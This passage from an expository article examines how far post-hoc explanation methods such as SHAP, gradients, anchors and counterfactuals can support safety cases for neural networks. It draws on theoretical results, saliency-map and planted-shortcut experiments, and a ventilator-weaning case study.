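| Camera second: (0, 1) to (1, 1) | 0 to 1, a rise of 1 | 0.5 to 1, a rise of 0.5 |
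| Average, the camera's score | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both models are symmetric in the two detectors, so the radar's score is also 0.5 in each. Integrated gradients gives the same scores. The camera's partial derivative along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) rises evenly from 0 to 1 in *f* and stays at 0.5 in *g*, so it averages 0.5 in both models.

Now suppose the camera is certain and the radar detects nothing. At (1, 0), *f* outputs 0 and *g* outputs 0.5, so the second car brakes and the first does not. Either behaviour can be dangerous, since the first car will hit a pedestrian whom the radar misses, and the second will brake in traffic because of one faulty sensor. The two models had the same output and scores at (1, 1), so an engineer who has only those can't tell which model is in the car.

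SHAP's equal scores for the two detectors are correct in both functions. In *f* the whole output depends on the detectors acting together, and an even split is a fair way to divide a joint effect. In *g* each detector contributes half by itself. The scores don't show whether the detectors act together or separately.

The gradient does tell these two models apart, since it is (1, 1) for *f* and (½, ½) for *g*. But one can choose a third model that the gradient does not separate from *f* either:

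*k*(*a*, *b*) = (*a*² + *b*²)/2 = *ab* + (*a* − *b*)²/2.

The second form shows that *k* equals *f* whenever the detectors agree and is very close to it when they nearly agree. At (1, 1) the two models have the same output, gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP scores. LIME also gives them the same weights if it samples the two scores independently and symmetrically around 1 and includes a constant in its fit. The anchor "both at least 0.65" is perfect for both models, and the strong counterfactual is the same, about (0.63, 0.63). At (1, 0), however, *k* outputs 0.5 and the car brakes, whereas with *f* it would have driven on.

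Explanations at (1, 0) would reveal the difference, but anyone who computes them has to run the model there and can see whether it brakes. It is easy to guess that (1, 0) is worth checking when there are only two features, but much harder to know which inputs to check when there are a million pixels.

An explanation of why the car braked should establish whether it would have braked without the radar, even for users who want only that one decision explained and don't expect to learn about other inputs. Without the radar, one of *f* and *g* would brake and the other would not.

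An engineer who already knew that the model was linear could identify it completely from the same explanation, because *g* is the only linear model that outputs 1 at (1, 1) and has scores of one half each against a baseline of (0, 0).

### When an explanation rules out other models

Günther and colleagues turn this dependence on prior knowledge into a general theory. Let *F* be the set of models that an observer considers possible before seeing anything. It might contain every decision tree of depth three, for example, or every differentiable function. Once the observer sees the output at *x*₀, the models that remain are those that agree with it:

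*F*(predict) = all *h* in *F* with *h*(*x*₀) = *M*(*x*₀).

Once the observer also sees the explanation, the models that remain are

*F*(explain) = all *h* in *F*(predict) that would receive the same explanation at *x*₀.

A model can have several valid anchors or counterfactuals, so for these methods the second set contains the models for which the given explanation is valid.

If the two sets are the same, the explanation is trivial. For example, "the output was 1" is a perfectly faithful explanation of an output of 1, but the observer already knew it. An explanation that excludes a few models may tell the observer little more. For example, a decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features and then gives a fixed output, so its gradient is zero except at a threshold. Learning that the gradient at *x*₀ is zero excludes only the trees with a threshold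 exactly at *x*₀.

Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if it makes the set of remaining models less complex, and they measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit random noise. Draw *n* inputs at random and toss a coin for each to label it +1 or −1. Then find the model in the set whose outputs match these labels best, and average the quality of the match over many repetitions. The result is the Rademacher complexity,

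*Rₙ*(*F*) = average of the largest value, over *h* in *F*, of (1/*n*) Σ σ*ᵢ h*(*xᵢ*),

where σ*ᵢ* is the label of input *xᵢ*. If outputs range from −1 to 1, a set that can match any labels has complexity 1. A set with only one model has complexity 0, since its matches and mismatches cancel out on average. Learning theorists use the same quantity, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes as a measure of expressiveness, to bound how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. An explanation is informative if *Rₙ*(*F*(explain)) is strictly smaller than *Rₙ*(*F*(predict)).

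By this standard a gradient is uninformative when *F* contains all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof works by surgery on a function:

1. Take any function *h* that agrees with *M* at *x*₀, and any *n* random inputs. Almost certainly none of them is exactly *x*₀, so some small ball around *x*₀ contains none of them.
2. Replace *h* with *M* in the inner half of the ball, leave *h* unchanged outside the ball, and join the two parts smoothly.
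3. The new function has the same gradient as *M* at *x*₀, and the same outputs as *h* on all *n* inputs. Whatever labels *h* could fit, a function with the right explanation can fit as well.

Explanations at many more points would not help, because the same surgery works around each of them.

SHAP also fails, even though it averages over a large part of the input space. Apart from the overall average output, SHAP scores at *x*₀ depend only on outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with *x*₀. If the features are continuous, random inputs almost never do. A sufficiently deep decision tree can therefore put a tiny box around each of the *n* inputs, give it any output, and correct the overall average elsewhere without changing the SHAP scores at *x*₀. Günther and colleagues prove the same result even for additive models, whose output is a sum of one function per feature,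 if those functions are deep trees. Additive models are usually considered the best case for SHAP, which recovers each feature's contribution to the sum at *x*₀, measured from its average.

The table lists results for the main methods. A Lipschitz function is one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple *L* of the change in input, and a bound on curvature limits how fast the gradient can change.

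| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | linear functions; functions with bounded gradient and curvature; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | trees of unlimited depth | trees of limited depth |
| Imperfect anchor | trees of unlimited depth | trees of limited depth |
| Perfect anchor | no class studied | trees of any depth |
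| Weak counterfactual | trees of unlimited depth; all continuous functions | trees of limited depth; Lipschitz functions, if the explanation includes the output at the counterfactual |
| Strong counterfactual | no class studied | trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

Limited depth helps because a tree of depth *K* has at most 2*ᴷ* leaves (endpoints). A tree of depth three has at most eight, and a counterfactual forces it to use one of them for an input with a different decision, which leaves fewer for fitting random labels. For gradient explanations, the curvature must be bounded as well as the gradient, because a bounded gradient could still change sharply within a tiny distance.

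Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are informative even when the set of possible models is huge. They are also the hardest to obtain, because each guarantees that no input in a whole region gets a different decision, and no amount of sampling can establish that. Günther and colleagues propose a similar remedy for gradients. The developer supplies the gradient with a radius *r* and a number δ, and attests that within distance *r* of *x*₀ the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance. Such a "locally stable" explanation is informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients. But the attestation covers every point in a ball, so someone has to prove it or build the model to ensure it.

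#### What "informative" leaves out

Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations of complex models give no "tangible information whatsoever" about the model. This is too strong in the ordinary sense of "information". If an anchor has 95% precision, then 95% of random inputs from its box get the same decision, which an engineer could use. It isn't information in the theory's sense because an unlimited tree can satisfy the 95% figure and still give any outputs on any finite list of other inputs. The theory's standard is right for the strict safety claim, which covers every input in the operating domain, but a fact about an average can help with the weaker claim, which allows some failures. However, engineers would normally estimate an anchor's precision by running the model on a sample, which is a form of testing and has the same limits.

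The term "informative" can also suggest too much, since any reduction in complexity qualifies, however small. Two trees of depth two can reproduce *f* and *g* at the four corners of the brake example, where each score is 0 or 1. The trees have the same SHAP scores at (1, 1) but disagree at (1, 0), so even with trees limited to depth two, the SHAP scores at (1, 1) don't determine the output at (1, 0). Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient, and they leave measuring how much an explanation conveys to future work.

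### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone can work out how a model responds to a feature near the input from the score an explanation method gives that feature. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital whether its X-ray model responds to a watermark on the image.

Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score the method would give it for its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients for suitably smooth models.

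The user has two hypotheses about how the output depends on a feature within some distance δ of its current value, such as "rising" and "falling", and applies some rule that turns scores into a verdict. The rule's specificity is the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when that one is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first when the second is true. Both figures are for the least favourable model. The theorem is that for every such rule

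specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin achieves equality, so no rule based on the scores can have a better guarantee.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood. Second, the model class must include functions that follow either hypothesis inside the neighbourhood and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, meet the second condition because they can reproduce any function made of such pieces. Linear models do not meet the second condition, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

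In a model with one feature, for example, completeness fixes the feature's score as the output at *x*₀ minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the output only away from *x*₀ can therefore give the score any value while leaving the model's behaviour near *x*₀ the same. A score of zero means only that the output at *x*₀ equals the average, and the model could be rising, falling or flat there. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

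The theorem concerns the worst-case model, but scores can also mislead on average. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the curves *axⁿ* − *x*, where *n* is a fixed power of at least 2 and *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compare the sign of the score at *x* = 1 with the sign of the curve's slope there. If the baseline distribution has a mean of zero and the mean of *xⁿ* under it is between ½ and 1, the two signs disagree in more than a quarter of cases.

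*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the main theorem unsurprising because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. It claims a more worrying result, that feature attribution fails on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features together. This could help in the brake example, where a method that credits the camera and radar as a pair would assign the whole output of *f* to the pair and the output of *g* to the two detectors separately. However, the number of possible groups doubles with every added feature, so someone has to choose which groups to score.

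Sometimes a simpler method works better. The plain gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, a task on which SHAP and integrated gradients may do no better than chance. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many inputs near *x*₀ and seeing what happens. If the model is Lipschitz with constant *L*, then *n* random trials within a range δ detect a response of size ε with sensitivity

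1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))*ⁿ*

and never raise a false alarm. With *L* = 1, five trials have a 92% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in one feature can shift the output by 1%. For ten pixels at once it takes about 20,000 trials, and on the same arithmetic twenty pixels would take around 200 million. The guarantee also depends on knowing *L*, since without it a narrow spike could lie between the trials.

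#### A correct score can still mislead

Some errors come from treating a claim about the model as a claim about the world. Suppose a camera's reading is the sum of an obstacle signal and glare, while a separate light sensor measures only the glare. The best linear model for recovering the obstacle signal subtracts the light sensor's reading from the camera's. Its gradient is (1, −1), so the light sensor's score is as large in magnitude as the camera's, although the light sensor's reading has no statistical connection with obstacles.

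Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports proofs that gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to suppressors. The score in the example is correct about the model, which uses the light sensor. But if an engineer took the score as a sign that the model had learned something irrelevant and removed the sensor, the brake would respond to glare.

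### If real networks are smoother than the worst case

These theorems can be criticised for covering every function in a class, including ones that no training run would produce. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory does not rule out extra structure, from the data or the training method, that makes attributions more reliable in practice. The theorems therefore do not prove that any particular explanation of a trained network is wrong, and only experiments can show how often such explanations fail.

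But ordinary smoothness doesn't solve the problem for SHAP. The models *f*, *g* and *k* are about as smooth as non-trivial functions can be, and their SHAP scores still don't determine the decision at (1, 0). Bilodeau and colleagues also note that their theorem needs only functions with limited slopes, so knowing that a network is Lipschitz isn't enough to solve the problem for SHAP or integrated gradients.

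Smoothness does help with gradients, but someone has to show that the network is smooth, and good test results are no evidence of that. For example, adding the ripple 0.01 sin(10,000*x*) to a straight line never changes the output by more than 0.01, so accuracy tests would hardly detect it, but it makes the slope swing between 100 below and 100 above its original value. Günther and colleagues prove that gradient explanations are uninformative for linear functions with small ripples of this kind. Measuring the gradient at many sampled inputs would give more relevant evidence, but it would still miss the points in between. ReLU networks don't meet the condition on curvature unless they are linear, because they consist of linear pieces and the gradient jumps wherever two pieces with different slopes meet.

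Suppose, though, that an engineer has somehow proved a limit β on curvature. For any model *h* that respects it,

*h*(*x*) ≥ *h*(*x*₀) + ∇*h*(*x*₀)·(*x* − *x*₀) − (β/2)‖*x* − *x*₀‖²,

where ∇*h* is the gradient. This inequality turns a gradient explanation into a safety claim. In the brake example, *f* and *k* both have β = 1. From the output of 1 and the gradient of (1, 1), the engineer can conclude that the car will brake at every input within a distance of 0.37 from (1, 1). With the same output and gradient but β = 1,000, the distance shrinks to 0.03. With no limit on curvature, the gradient guarantees nothing at any distance.

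A limit on the slope can support much the same claim without any explanation. Neither *f* nor *k* is steeper than √2 over the range of possible scores, so moving a distance *r* from (1, 1) lowers the output by at most √2·*r*. An engineer who had proved this could guarantee braking for all scores within 0.42 of (1, 1), a larger distance than the gradient and the curvature limit together can guarantee. The gradient still helps in some directions. If only the radar's score falls, for example, the gradient and the curvature limit extend the guarantee to 0.48.

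## How post-hoc explanations perform in experiments

Most experiments testing explanations of real networks have used image classifiers. Researchers usually display a feature attribution for an image as a saliency map, a picture in which the highest-scoring pixels are the brightest.

### Whether an explanation depends on what the network learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network has learned, so it ought to change any explanation of the network's behaviour. They randomised the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. The networks ranged from small classifiers of handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large photograph classifier of the time.

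In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the last layer that still preserves where things are in the image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network.

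Integrated gradients had mixed results. The signs of the scores changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird was still visible in a map of a bird photograph. The method multiplies the gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline in any network, and the map keeps the shape of the picture. An engineer judging by eye could easily mistake a map of a random network for a sensible explanation.

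Two papers from 2021 disputed parts of this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* computed integrated gradients without the multiplication and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including this one, responds to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argued that the choice of images can confound the test. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network and passed.

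The case against guided backpropagation is therefore weaker than it looked in 2018. The principle behind the tests is still sound, since a map that doesn't depend on the network can't help anyone debug it. But passing them is weak evidence for a method, because a procedure that turned the weights into an arbitrary pattern of dots would pass both tests without explaining anything.

### Whether it reveals a defect nobody was looking for

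Networks often learn shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. One network trained to detect pneumonia relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Test images from the same collection usually contain the same shortcut, so a network that relies on it can still score well. A saliency map might reveal the problem if it highlighted the marker.

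Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in training data to test whether post-hoc explanations could detect them. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the planted signal, they added the signal to images from other classes. They counted the network as defective if this switched more than 85% of its answers to the signal's class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

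They then compared each method's maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On their similarity scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. In the table, the first number is for the defective network and the second is for the sound one.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
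| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag in both defective and sound networks, so an engineer who saw it marked could not safely conclude that the network was using it. For dogs, the gradient's map was slightly closer to the ideal when the network did not rely on the tag. All the methods did poorly even at showing that defective networks relied on the blurred background.

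These tests assume that the engineer has an image containing the tag. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only images without it, and a saliency map can't highlight something that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that misclassified a sheep because of a patch planted in its training images. The patch was absent from the test image, so Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep.

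Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without explanations, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4. With each of the three kinds of explanation tested, it was 3 among participants who weren't warned about shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues reasonably treat this as a failure, because a rating of 3 is not a rejection, but the explanations had some effect. With two of the three kinds, unwarned participants still gave a sound classifier a median of 4, so they could tell it from a defective one to some extent.

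Even among participants who had been told about possible shortcuts, only the group using TCAV rejected the defective classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative finding on unknown shortcuts, though the claim in its subtitle is only that some explanations "may be effective".

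#### Pooling many explanations

A shortcut that is easy to overlook in one explanation may stand out across many. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained classifiers on clips in which a target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Their system, which was not told what to look for, used an explanation method to pick out the most important moments in each clip, six audio-language models to describe them, and another language model to list the descriptions that kept recurring.

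Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut. One trained to recognise liquids, for example, had a recall of 0.85 on clips with a woman speaking and 0.58 on clips without. The system identified the shortcut in three of the four. In the fourth, where birdsong came with wind, it reported only a "continuous sound". It reported no shortcut for the classifier that had not learned one.

This is the best result so far for unknown shortcuts, but three detections out of four are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. A person also has to recognise which descriptions point to a problem. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the descriptions included "beep" and "explosion". The beeps came from music that the system had cut off abruptly, and "explosion" was a misdescription of the applause.

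Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, examined an older way of pooling explanations, which sorts saliency maps into clusters in the hope that each cluster represents a different strategy. They made the conditions deliberately hard. In one set-up, 98% of the images in each class fitted the shortcut, leaving eight training images in each group that broke the pattern. The clustering struggled with such imbalance and with complex shortcuts, such as using a person's gender to predict blond hair. Explanations were more useful for repairing models. Correction methods based on them generally outperformed the alternatives, and the most consistent one added counterfactual images to the training data.

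Engineers can also look for shortcuts without attributions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose suspicious patterns in the training text of a classifier that predicts whether one sentence contradicts another. For instance, the word "never" is unusually common in contradictions. They then edited each pattern out of the text while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. This confirmed nine of ten patterns for the network BERT but only six for RoBERTa, so a pattern in the data doesn't prove that a particular network uses it. The edits test that directly, but only for patterns the language model proposed.

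### Whether methods agree with each other

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 of 25 data scientists said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a network that predicted a criminal-risk score from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for some defendants. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words in the same positions. On images, rank correlations ranged from 0.90 between LIME and SHAP when they scored large patches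 to 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad when they scored single pixels.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the braking score is 2*a* + *b*, where *a* is the camera's score and *b* the radar's, and the input is (0.2, 0.8). The gradient is (2, 1), which ranks the camera first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (0.4, 0.8), which ranks the radar first. A small change in the camera's score would affect the output more than an equal change in the radar's, but the radar's score contributed more to this output.

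Krishna and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the risk-score data, the gradient agreed consistently with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. Integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between explanation methods is informative only when the methods are meant to compute the same quantity, and that most reported disagreements don't meet this condition. On this view, the methods are less at fault, but the distinction helps only users who know which quantity they need. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

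A single method can also give inconsistent explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) summarises earlier findings that LIME's output depends on the random inputs it draws, and that SHAP's depends on how the features are represented.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the explanation method fixed and varied the model. Across 24 datasets, 35.4% of pairs of models that made identical predictions had SHAP rankings with a correlation below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so both explanations can be faithful and the disagreement doesn't count against SHAP. But developers who replace a model with one of another type can't assume that the old explanations still hold, even if every prediction on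 the test data stays the same.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) warn in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a party with an interest in the outcome can manipulate explanations. This matters in safety assurance because the developer seeking approval often supplies the evidence.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A doctor who works with an AI system should follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Explanations can help the doctor do both, or they can make wrong outputs more convincing.

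*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites mixed evidence on whether explanations help people use AI. In the most favourable result, from Senoner and colleagues (2024), radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with an AI system that provided saliency maps than with one that did not. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance on AI, while Vered and colleagues (2023) found that they sometimes increased it. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found cases in which people and AI together did worse with explanations than without.

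The type of task may account for some of these differences. A saliency map on an X-ray directs the radiologist to a patch of lung that they can then examine. The map can help even if it describes the network's computation poorly. If a system instead predicts a patient's risk of dying within a year and lists age and blood pressure as reasons, the doctor has nothing comparable to check. Hatherley and colleagues call for more research on the conditions under which explanations help.

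Users' reports of trust are no substitute for measuring errors. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations that offered no insight produced similar levels of trust to real ones.

Average accuracy can also hide a rise in missed errors. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100. Without explanations, doctors catch 40% of its errors and wrongly overrule 5% of its correct outputs, so they reach the right answer in 89.5 cases. With explanations, they trust the system more, catching only 20% of its errors but wrongly overruling only 1% of its correct outputs. They now reach the right answer in 91.1 cases, but the number of system errors they miss has risen from six to eight. A safety case that relies on the doctor as a check on the system needs the rate at which doctors catch errors, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

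### Measuring faithfulness

Some of these failures are specific to particular methods, and better methods might fix them. Examples are the map that traces the outline of the picture regardless of what the network has learned, and the vague description of wind as a "continuous sound". It is harder to check whether a new method is more faithful, because nobody knows the true reason for a real network's output.

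Researchers therefore use indirect measures. A common one removes the features with the highest scores and records how much the output changes. But a photograph with grey squares over it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the image is damaged, not because those pixels were the reason for the original output. Remove and Retrain avoids this problem by retraining the network without those features, but it then tests a different network from the one that needed explaining.

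Measures of faithfulness also disagree with each other. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, compared how several of these measures ranked the same methods. Two had no correlation with the rest. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks methods on each measure separately and reports how widely the ranks vary. This shows how much the measures disagree, but not which one is right.

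The best available way to know what a network relies on is to plant the feature, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the hospital tag. They confirmed the tag's effect by adding it to other images. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a similar test, in which researchers added coughs to recordings used to train an emotion classifier. The best explanation method located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

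Even when experimenters plant the reason for a model's answers, some doubt remains about the correct explanation. In the cough experiment, the method also gave some importance to the cough when it explained a classifier trained on clean recordings. The researchers thought this reasonable, since a classifier that has rarely encountered a cough may well react to one. Some of the apparent false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' table could also reflect a real effect, because they counted a network as free of the defect even if the tag switched up to 10% of its answers. Their ideal map also assumes that a defective network uses only the tag, although it may use the bones as well.

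Planted reasons also tend to be simple, such as a tag or a cough that appears in one place. A real network may combine hundreds of weak cues that have no name, and a method that finds planted reasons might not find those cues.

A developer could still learn something about an explanation method by planting shortcuts in copies of the network they intend to use. If the method found all 30 planted shortcuts, the three-over-*n* rule would give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about one in ten shortcuts of that kind. But the rule requires a random sample of the shortcuts that matter, and a developer can't draw one when some of those shortcuts are ones nobody has thought of.

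## What explanations can contribute to a safety case

Post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to justify confidence in a network by themselves. But a safety case consists of many smaller claims, and an explanation may be good enough evidence for some of them. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on a medical system and drew up the resulting safety argument, including the parts they had not completed.

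### Weaning patients from a ventilator

Intensive care patients who cannot breathe unaided are connected to a ventilator by a tube in the windpipe. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient suffers more discomfort and remains at risk of complications such as pneumonia. Jia and colleagues trained a network on hospital records to predict whether a patient will be ready for extubation, the removal of the tube, in the next hour. It uses 25 features, including age, blood pressure and ventilator settings. The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely".

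They compared six types of model by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen ready patient above a randomly chosen unready one. A convolutional network reached 0.92, while logistic regression, the best of the readable models, reached 0.83. They chose the network for its performance and used post-hoc methods to explain it.

One explanation concerned the training data. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, so they may not have been ready when doctors removed it. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient about whom the two disagreed. This patient was not ready, and only the network trained without the failed extubations got it right. To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how each training example *z* affects the error on a test example *t*:

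I(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *L* is the model's error on an example, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error. A positive value means that giving *z* slightly more weight in training would increase the error on *t*. Three of the 15 most harmful training examples were failed extubations, and Jia and colleagues left the whole group out of the training data.

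This is a reason to suspect those records, but it comes from a single test patient. Both networks had already been trained, so comparing how often each one classified a patient as ready too early would have given stronger evidence. The paper reports only that accuracy changed slightly. The excluded patients are also the ones in whom the hazard may have occurred, so a safety case would need to show how the network performs on people like them.

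To find out which features the network relies on, they used DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. The features with the highest average scores over the dataset were the patient's level of sedation, the fraction of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Clinicians and the medical literature supported this ranking. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero, as expected. However, if positive and negative scores were averaged together, a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others could also score near zero. The reference input set every feature to its lowest recorded value, a combination unlikely to occur in a real patient.

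Finally, Jia and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman. The network gave her a score of 0.93, and a score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. The search found three altered versions of her record that scored below 0.5, each with at least five features changed. They took this as a sign of robustness for this patient but acknowledged that one patient is not enough. The evidence is incomplete even for her, because these are weak counterfactuals and a smaller change might also have worked. All three versions include a completed breathing trial, a different ventilator mode and a lower pressure setting. Running the network with only one or two of those changes would be an easy further check.

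The top claim in the safety argument is that the model meets the requirement for timely prediction. Supporting claims cover the data, the choice of algorithm, the training and the final checks. The influence scores support the choice of trained model, the DeepLIFT scores support a claim of valid clinical association, and the counterfactuals support a claim of robustness. Jia and colleagues leave the claims about data quality and software correctness undeveloped.

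They consider the explanations valuable because doctors who can't read the network can still apply their judgement to a list of important features. They do not consider the explanations sufficient, because researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, and an explanation describes what a model does without showing that it is right. A hospital would often need a clinical trial as well. The argument also lacks a figure for how often the network would call a patient ready too early, which no explanation could supply. The area under the curve does not provide this figure, because it summarises performance over all possible thresholds and a hospital would have to choose one.

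### What an explanation supports in each role

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument that a model is interpretable enough for a stated purpose. The developer has to show that the method is faithful enough and gives the right kind of explanation, and that the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and place, in a format that suits them.

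Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another turns the map into a diagnosis. Nobody can interpret how either network works internally, but clinicians can follow the system's logic because they normally work in the same two steps. Ward and Habli call this explanation clearly faithful because it is the system's own structure. It is faithful about the order of the steps, but it doesn't show that the second network interprets the map as a clinician would. Clinicians are therefore better placed to catch an error in the map than a misinterpretation of a correct map.

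The pattern shows whether an explanation suits its purpose. How much that adds to a safety case depends on the purpose.

#### Finding faults during development

Explanations are most useful to developers looking for faults, because even one confirmed fault is worth knowing about. An explanation supports the claim that the data or the model has a particular defect. Developers then need a test showing that the defect affects the outputs, and another test after the repair. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because explanation methods often missed planted shortcuts in experiments. A safety case can therefore cite the faults that explanations helped to remove, but it needs other evidence that few remain.

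#### Checking that the model relies on sensible features

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, compared two networks for the weaning task that had similar accuracies (86.5% and 87.1%). DeepLIFT gave age and gender more importance in the second network, while the first relied more on factors a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. A regulator would not have seen this difference from the accuracies alone. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, since ignoring a characteristic such as gender rarely removes the risk of bias.

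Explanations can support the claim that the model relies on factors that experts recognise as relevant. Jia and colleagues prefer lists of features to rules for this purpose, because clinicians find it easier to agree on which factors matter than on how to combine them. But a model can be dangerous because of how it combines them. The multiplying and averaging brakes gave equal importance to the same two sensors, but only one of the brakes stopped when the radar detected nothing. Developers therefore need to change the important features, separately and together, and check that the output responds sensibly. They also need results from other hospitals, because a network that relies on familiar factors doesn't necessarily make fewer dangerous errors.

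#### Supporting an operator

For an explanation in this role, the safety case needs to show that people make fewer dangerous errors when they see it. The evidence is a trial that measures how often those people catch the system's mistakes.

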